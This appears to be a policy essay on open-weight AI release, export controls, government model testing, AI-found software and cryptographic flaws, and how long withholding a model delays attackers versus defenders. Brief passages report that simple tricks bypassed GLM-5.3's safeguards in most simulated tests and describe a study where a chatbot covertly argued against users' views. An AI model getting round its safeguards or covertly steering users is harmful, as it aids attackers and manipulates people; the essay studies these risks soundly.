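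A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished. The Act does not forbid publishing weights, but according to its introduction, early notice is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to open-source, because the necessary measures may be harder to take after release. The same concern about irreversible copies led Shevlane to propose structured access. However, the Act cites other legal texts and no research papers, so it gives no evidence that the idea came from Oxford.

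Some of the duties suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. Protecting weights against theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them, and the developer of an open-weight model may never hear of a serious incident involving a copy on someone else's computer.

### Access for government testers in Britain

Britain chose to get access to models through voluntary agreements. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do the testing. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Each company decided how much access the testers got.

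The agreements resemble Shevlane's suggestion that outsiders should study a model while its developer keeps control of it. They matter most for closed models, because a government can test an open-weight model without permission once it is public. The two institutes did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it well below other leading models in hacking ability.

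### The American measures of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, moved American policy closer to the British arrangement. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this review to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

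The government also helps choose the trusted partners, to protect essential infrastructure. Officials are to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including the frontier models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This is *defender-first access*, in which selected defenders get a capability before it becomes generally available. It addresses several conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication often fails to meet, such as getting people to work on a fix and then distributing it. But the order doesn't mention structured access, marginal risk or open weights, and it cites no research. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, is a more obvious precedent.

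Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order led Anthropic to switch both models off worldwide. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, describes such controls as "unprecedented". The January 2025 rule had concerned sending model weights abroad, but in June the government treated the use of a hosted model as an export. US officials had generally advised that foreigners can use software over the internet without the software itself being exported.

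Anthropic objected that people could get the same capability from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, was using an argument from marginal risk against restrictions on a hosted model. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

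### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. It came close to the best American models overall and cost much less to use. On 20 July, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), Axios reported that parts of the administration were again considering measures that would amount to a ban. Officials had discussed four such measures in 2025:

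- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off Americans' access to their technology without a licence
- having security agencies publish a warning that would discourage US companies from using the models
- letting US companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains

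Colleagues who opposed regulation had stopped all four, but some had since left the government. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months.

Senior officials then separated their complaint about China from the question of open weights. They accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it had trained Kimi on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, said ordinary distillation was useful but covert, industrial-scale copying was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for such copying. In *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Axios pointed out that this distinction would let the government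 punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

American technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July. It begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet and much of the US military. The signers also feared that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems, as Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. OpenAI signed the letter, although two days earlier the Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as sharing Anthropic's position.

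Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei also opposed a ban, and Anthropic published his reasons. If the danger is criminals using the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, a ban on US businesses would miss them, because such criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. If the danger is Chinese military power, it doesn't matter whether a model is open, and the worst case may be a model that developers train in secret for the army. He wanted to stop sales of advanced chips to China, act against industrial distillation, and have all capable models tested. These measures would also hinder some of Anthropic's cheaper competitors, but that doesn't weaken his objection to the ban.

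Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about the offense–defense balance. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. Seven years after GPT-2, advocates of openness still cited the history of open-source software, and their critics still replied that some dangers are harder to fix than software flaws. Amodei didn't name Shevlane or Dafoe in his statement, or use the term structured access.

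### Open models and the voluntary review

Eleven days after the letter, officials showed AI companies their framework for the voluntary review but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed models and stated that nothing in it restricted open models after their release. The June order had not distinguished between open and closed models. During the review, a company would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs.

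The exemption applied to all open models, including American ones. It is hard to justify on safety grounds because testing before release matters most for open models, as EU lawmakers had recognised in 2024.

The exemption for open models may have mattered little at first. A voluntary review could hardly have covered Moonshot, and in July Axios had described powerful American alternatives to the Chinese models as limited at best. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the review was never the right tool for Chinese models. Other experts thought the exemption might give Chinese developers an advantage. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told the companies they might extend the review to open models later.

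No ban on Chinese open-weight models followed. In July, one newsletter thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the administration had not listed any over distillation. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

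In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require US companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairmen were already investigating companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash.

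Disclosure might make companies less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but it would do nothing about misuse, because criminals wouldn't comply. It would also treat very different uses of Chinese models alike. Thomson Reuters, for example, substantially retrained its copy of Qwen and runs it entirely on its own systems, though John Moolenaar, one of the chairmen, thinks some risk remains even with those measures. Chinese models were popular enough to make a ban expensive. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, and a US government website had used one from Alibaba to search proposed regulations.

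### Export controls and free speech

A government that wanted to restrict open weights would face legal as well as practical difficulties. Export controls require permission before something leaves the country, but once a developer publishes weights, there is no shipment left to stop. Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei's proposal on chips is an example, since it would make future models harder to train without trying to recall those already published.

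Requiring permission to publish model weights might violate the First Amendment in the United States, which protects speech. The nearest precedent concerns encryption software, which Americans in the 1990s needed a licence to put on the internet. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

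Free-speech protection is harder to establish for model weights than for source code, because programmers read code and use it to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can read a model's billions of numbers in the same way. Still, researchers may publish weights so that colleagues can check a result, as they do with code or data. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. When the government licenses speech, American courts usually expect clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Such protections would also address part of Sacks's concern by making it harder for officials to delay a competitor's model without giving a reason.

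### China's position

The most important open-weight releases of 2026 came from China, so the American debate depends partly on what Beijing allows. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Xi Jinping said in July that countries should encourage open source and openness, and Webster thinks some observers read too much into this when they took it as a promise that the releases would continue. Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness goes back to a Chinese government plan from 2017, before large language models existed. In July, Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

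The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, and Webster sees several reasons why it hasn't. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers, and they put pressure on American rivals' prices. US chip controls also help explain the strategy, because a company with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model. It needs fewer chips if users run the model on their own computers. Export controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to publish weights, which the controls can't restrict.

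Some observers expect Beijing to change course once open models help dissidents. Webster doubts this because running the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

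## Can defences be built and spread in time?

Shevlane and Dafoe expected the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits to be harder to fix than software flaws, but they did not measure how hard either kind was to fix. This became easier to measure for software in 2026, because AI models began finding flaws in very large numbers and Anthropic published a running count of how many were fixed.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

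On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own code for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

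Other defenders get less access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use the company's models without some of the safeguards that block hacking requests. Since August, business customers can also have Mythos 5, an update of Mythos Preview, scan their code. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that these customers receive the results but can't use the model directly. Such scans give defenders most of what they need and leave a dishonest customer little to misuse, provided that Anthropic checks who owns the code. The US government's June order set up a similar arrangement, in which officials help choose which defenders get access first.

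Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. About 200 had Mythos Preview, roughly one in a thousand at most. But these 200 write or run software that many others depend on. Anthropic thought that, for most of the 200, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A patch from Microsoft, for example, also protects users outside Glasswing if they install it.

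People disagree about how much of a head start this was. The security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If Schneier is right, attackers can find the flaws with models already on sale, so restricting Mythos kept less from them than Anthropic supposed, and fixing the flaws is more urgent.

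### More reports than repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Most partners don't publish such figures, so outsiders can't calculate the partners' overall repair rate.

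Outsiders can follow the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic reports what it finds to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's first update and from Alan Coopersmith's message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

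| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixes released | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic sent out about 150 reports a week and maintainers released about 23 fixes a week. At that pace, the maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

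That calculation probably makes the situation look worse than it is, since fixes lag behind reports and not every report needs one. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often because maintainers asked it to. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. It rated 91.5% of one set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly, according to an analysis cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*.

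*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a lower count of 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen traced the difference to the definition of a fix. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number seems to be the better measure of repair, but even by that count, seven in eight reports have no known fix.

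VulnCheck also found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The flaws may be of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have come in time, but the count doesn't show which.

Individual repairs are still fast. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, which is consistent with the "matter of weeks" in the Oxford paper. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so including those still waiting would raise it. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster than the volunteers. In three weeks they used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 for the volunteers, though the two groups may have had very different flaws to fix. Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to businesses controlling their own code, whereas open-source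 repairs usually go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

### Is software still easy to patch?

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that identify genuine websites to a device, so an attacker could have set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers released a patch, but each manufacturer with wolfSSL in its products still has to add the new version to its own software, and each owner then has to install the update. Anthropic's dashboard records the maintainers' patch but not these later steps.

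A fix can be written but never reach users. Roi Nisimi, a security researcher, looked for fixes that programmers had made in a project's main code but never carried over to the versions people run (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). These missing fixes used to be very hard to find, but are now easy for anyone to find, including attackers. The public fix shows where the flaw is, and anyone running the released version still has that flaw.

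AI also reduces the time available for patching. By long-standing convention, someone who finds a security flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this wait now protects people less, because AI agents can build a working attack from small public clues.

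Rushing out fixes can also cause problems. In *The next circle of security hell* (2026), Michał Górny, who packages software for the Gentoo version of Linux, warns that maintainers must check whether each proposed fix is valid or breaks something else. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The companies and the government found no sign of a common cause or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. Although the NSA outage is only one confirmed case, it shows why a hospital might sensibly test a patch for a week before installing it.

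AI can also help defenders by ruling out some flaws in advance. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs about 123 open-source libraries. A proof covers every input within stated limits, while testing checks only some of them. Such proofs used to take a great deal of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

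Most of the flaws catalogued on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data, and some of the new proofs rule out errors of this kind. The guarantees are narrow, though. One covers single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, on inputs up to a set size. In some cases Claude had to patch the code before the proof would work, and people running the old version get no benefit until they update.

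The Oxford paper's assumption therefore still holds for a single flaw in well-staffed software that updates itself, but much less well for thousands of flaws at once in code that volunteers maintain. One of the paper's conditions was how many more people would start working on a solution after a disclosure. If the number of reports grows and the number of maintainers doesn't, each report gets less attention. Money may help. Anthropic has offered \$35 million in credits for open-source security work, and industry coalitions were forming for the same purpose by September (Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

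### HAWK, a scheme nobody was using yet

Cryptography is a useful test because nobody can patch a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Defenders can only switch to a different method, which is harder the more people already use the old one.

On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about \$100,000.

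HAWK's security rests on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker who wants the secret key has to solve a hard problem on blocks of the lattice, and the work grows exponentially with the size of the block. HAWK's designers confirmed that the new attack roughly halves the necessary block size, according to The Hacker News (2026). If a block of size $\beta$ takes about $2^{c\beta}$ steps, for some constant $c$, then half the size takes

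$$2^{c\beta/2} = \sqrt{2^{c\beta}}.$$

An attack that should have needed $2^{128}$ steps, far beyond any computer, would need about $2^{64}$, which a rich attacker could manage.

Nearly every condition in the Oxford framework favoured publishing the attack. Attackers gained almost nothing, since no one was protecting real messages with HAWK. The designers could absorb the result at once and had helped Anthropic verify it. The remedy was to withdraw the scheme, which they did the next day, and no fix had to be distributed because nobody had installed it. If Anthropic had kept quiet, HAWK might have become a standard, and somebody else with \$100,000 might have found the attack afterwards.

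### The December announcement

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

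This time a remedy exists, since the newer US post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, but even the organisations moving fastest expect to need months to adopt it, and others will need years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year had already brought the deadline for US government systems forward from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029.

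Some equipment can't be switched to new encryption. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to list where they use the affected kind of cryptography and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. It also warned that some devices on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). These devices are much like the master-key locks in the Oxford paper. The NSA also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. Changing the encryption in 2027 won't protect a message recorded in 2026 if adversaries later learn to decrypt it.

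The framework therefore supports keeping the methods secret, at least for now. An attacker could use them as soon as they were published, but a hospital couldn't replace its equipment that fast. The main argument against secrecy is counterfactual possession. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, so a third group may well find them too, and the companies point out that other laboratories, not all of them American, are advancing. This limits how long secrecy can help, but it doesn't justify publishing before defenders have acted.

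Announcing a weakness without describing it is a compromise. Defenders learn that they need to move to newer cryptography, but attackers also learn that there is something to find, which may persuade some of them to look. Without the details, the owners of computer systems can't tell which ones are most exposed, so they have to treat all the older cryptography as suspect. Agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia, along with eight large technology companies, have urged a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), but Britain's cybersecurity agency still recommends a measured approach for most users.

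Earlier the same week, Anthropic had published other results that weaken the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It said that these posed no practical danger, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Publishing the results seems right, since other cryptographers can study the problem while there is still time. But the results also mean that the standards people are moving to may one day need replacing. The NSA accordingly gives as much weight to being able to swap algorithms as to the strength of any particular one.

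### Fraud and machine-written reports

The Oxford paper's example of a social weakness was the cloned voice of a chief executive. A bank in Project Glasswing faced a related fraud in 2026, when a criminal broke into a customer's email account, made deceptive telephone calls and tried to have \$1.5 million transferred. Mythos Preview helped the bank notice and stop the payment. Anthropic does not say whether the voice on the telephone was artificial, and it has an interest in publicising the case. Still, the case suggests that a defender may not need to recognise a fake voice if it can recognise a suspicious payment. A bank can check payments for all its customers at once, though it may miss a grandparent withdrawing cash for someone who is posing as a grandchild.

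The large sums some firms have lost to cloned voices are a poor guide to whether defences work, because they leave out attempts that failed when somebody rang back to check. Victims may also never learn whether the voice was cloned or came from a good mimic.

With text, the 2019 debate was mostly about whether software could detect machine writing. Open-source maintainers now face a version of this problem, since people send them large numbers of AI-written reports about supposed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, spent hours in May checking five flaws listed as confirmed in a Mythos report, and found that one was real but minor. Curl has published 34 later reports from Anthropic's scanner. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers rejected 19 of these and confirmed six as minor, and nine are still pending.

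A perfect detector of AI text would hardly help curl, because some AI-written reports are correct. Maintainers need to know whether the flaw is real, and a demonstration that reproduces it is better evidence than the prose style. So they have been changing their procedures. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which saves its developers from handling them privately but also lets attackers read them. Górny says that nearly every programme paying rewards for reported flaws has closed because of worthless submissions. That is surely an exaggeration, but where programmes have closed, honest researchers have lost their rewards too.

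These are repairs to a social system, and they fit the Oxford argument quite well. They are possible and sometimes quick, but each project has to make its own and give up something useful to do so.

### Persuasion

Defences against persuasion look weaker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A swindler could use that ability as easily as a charity could, and it is hard to see how to defend people against it, since they need to remain open to good arguments.

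*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested, with 3,160 people, the common fear that a chatbot could gradually shift opinions without its users noticing. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

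The small covert effect is reassuring, although it concerns one policy and a chatbot that couldn't raise the subject itself. The large open effect counts against Hugh Zhang's 2019 argument that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, because open persuasion worked even though its purpose wasn't hidden. The experiment doesn't refute Zhang, who was writing about deception, since an honest argument doesn't deceive anyone. But it does suggest that telling people a machine is trying to persuade them would be a weak defence. Neither study tested a defence directly.

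### What would settle the comparison

Shevlane and Dafoe's claim needs the same measurement for software and for social systems. One candidate is the time during which attackers can exploit a weakness that most people haven't yet repaired:

$$W = \max(0,\; T_{\text{repair}} + T_{\text{spread}} - T_{\text{attack}}).$$

Here $T_{\text{repair}}$ is the time from discovering the weakness to having a working remedy, $T_{\text{spread}}$ is the time from then until, say, 90% of those at risk have adopted it, and $T_{\text{attack}}$ is the time from discovery until attackers can use the weakness. Suppose maintainers patch a flaw in two weeks, users take ten more to install the patch, and attackers can use the flaw four weeks after its discovery. The exposure is eight weeks. A company can write a call-back rule against cloned voices in a day, but if it takes three years for 90% of companies to adopt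 one and criminals are ready now, the exposure is about three years.

For software, much of the data already exists. Anthropic's ledger gives dates for many of the reports and patches, and companies that distribute updates can see how many machines have installed them. Researchers would need to combine the two, use the maintainers' severity ratings instead of Claude's, and report businesses separately from volunteer projects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends measuring how fast defenders deploy a tool and how many of them have it, and that applies here too. For cryptography, researchers could measure the share of systems that have moved to the new standards by a given date, and separately count the devices that can never move.

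Defences in social systems need to be tested with experiments. Researchers could randomly assign some companies to adopt a call-back rule, have actors telephone all the companies with cloned voices, and count how many fraudulent payments go through and how many genuine ones the rule delays. They could repeat the calls a year later to see whether staff still follow the rule. To test defences against persuasion, they could warn half the participants before the conversation, or give them a second chatbot that argues the other side, and measure how much of the 21-point shift remains.

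To learn what difference publication makes, which none of these measurements would show, researchers would have to compare similar weaknesses whose finders published them at different times. For each weakness, they would record whether the remedy or the first attack came sooner after publication.

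## Whom does withholding delay?

Defences take months to build and spread, and a developer can provide some of that time by withholding a dangerous model. But withholding also keeps the model from most defenders. A hospital outside Project Glasswing had no more access to Claude Mythos Preview than a criminal did. Withholding protects people only if it slows attackers more than defenders, which depends on how soon each group can get something equivalent elsewhere.

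### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most obvious substitute for a closed model is an open-weight model that is just as good. After GPT-2 one took roughly four to seven months to appear, and after GPT-3 at least 21. Researchers now estimate this lag by giving many models the same tests. They note the day an open-weight model's weights become public and look back to the day when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

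| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had reached 93 days.

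Other methods give somewhat longer lags. In May, the research group Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task each model can complete, though Mozilla advocates openness. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

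Extrapolating from any one index is risky. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on an Artificial Analysis index and projected that open models' lag would reach zero on the date in its title. Dborin didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of three months on a different index from the same firm.

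All these figures compare public models. A company may have had an equally good model in private for months, so the time between when an ability is first built and when it is freely available could be longer than the measured lag. A general index can also hide large differences in the abilities that matter for misuse.

### Hacking ability and Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks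 would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older.

AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on this, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps yet with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the estimate didn't measure how long open-weight models would take to match those two.

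Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out the same month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding, contradicting estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. But Moonshot acknowledged in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model still trailed those rivals overall.

K3 trailed much further in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code, while K3 turned none. These were preliminary results from a few tests. K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts,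 and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and then published them. The weights came out slightly less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treated the release as the end of the defenders' head start, since attackers could now download a model that builds complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between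 64% and 100% of the time.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and Epoch AI's figures suggest a longer head start. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic and Epoch AI could both be right, since a model can build complete attacks without being as good at building them as Mythos is.

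### Turning the Oxford factors into rates

Withholding a model can delay people for more or less time than it takes an equivalent to become public, depending on who they are. An intelligence service might steal a closed model's weights long before then, while a small hospital might lack the hardware to run even a free model. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running K3.

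Daniel Commey's July 2026 model, in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore treats each group separately. It expresses two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors as rates: how quickly people would get an equivalent anyway, and how quickly defenders can put a protection in place. Suppose a developer restricts a model, and a group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, at a rate of $\lambda$ per year. Then the probability that it still has none after $t$ years is

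$$e^{-\lambda t},$$

and its average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. The rates for different routes add up. If an attacker could steal the weights at a rate of 0.5 a year and a comparable foreign release arrives at a rate of 0.45, the total is 0.95. Other routes include building a similar model, distillation, and buying access through a middleman.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Still without a substitute after one year |
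|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Very long | Nearly 100% |

The rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once, so the last column is also the share of each group that has access after a year only because of the release. By that measure, publication helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, because a larger share of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway.

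This leaves out how much good or harm each group does with the model, so it doesn't by itself justify release. Publication helps opportunistic attackers most, since they have no other way to get such a model. Suppose access for all defenders would prevent 100 units of harm, and access for all sophisticated adversaries would cause 100. Release then prevents about 50 units and causes about 39, a net reduction of 11. If access for all the opportunists would cause more than about 11 units, release does more harm than good, even before considering that the weights can never be taken back. The result also changes if the model is more useful for attack than for defence, or if defenders find substitutes faster. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, Commey calculates that release adds 3.7 times as much access for adversaries as for defenders.

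The assumption about opportunists fits the measured lags least well. If open-weight models keep catching up within four to seven months, opportunists who can run them will have a substitute by then. GLM-5.3 has about a ninth as many parameters as K3, and running models is getting cheaper. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about \$85 with Opus 4.5, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't get as far. Withholding might therefore delay opportunists by only months.

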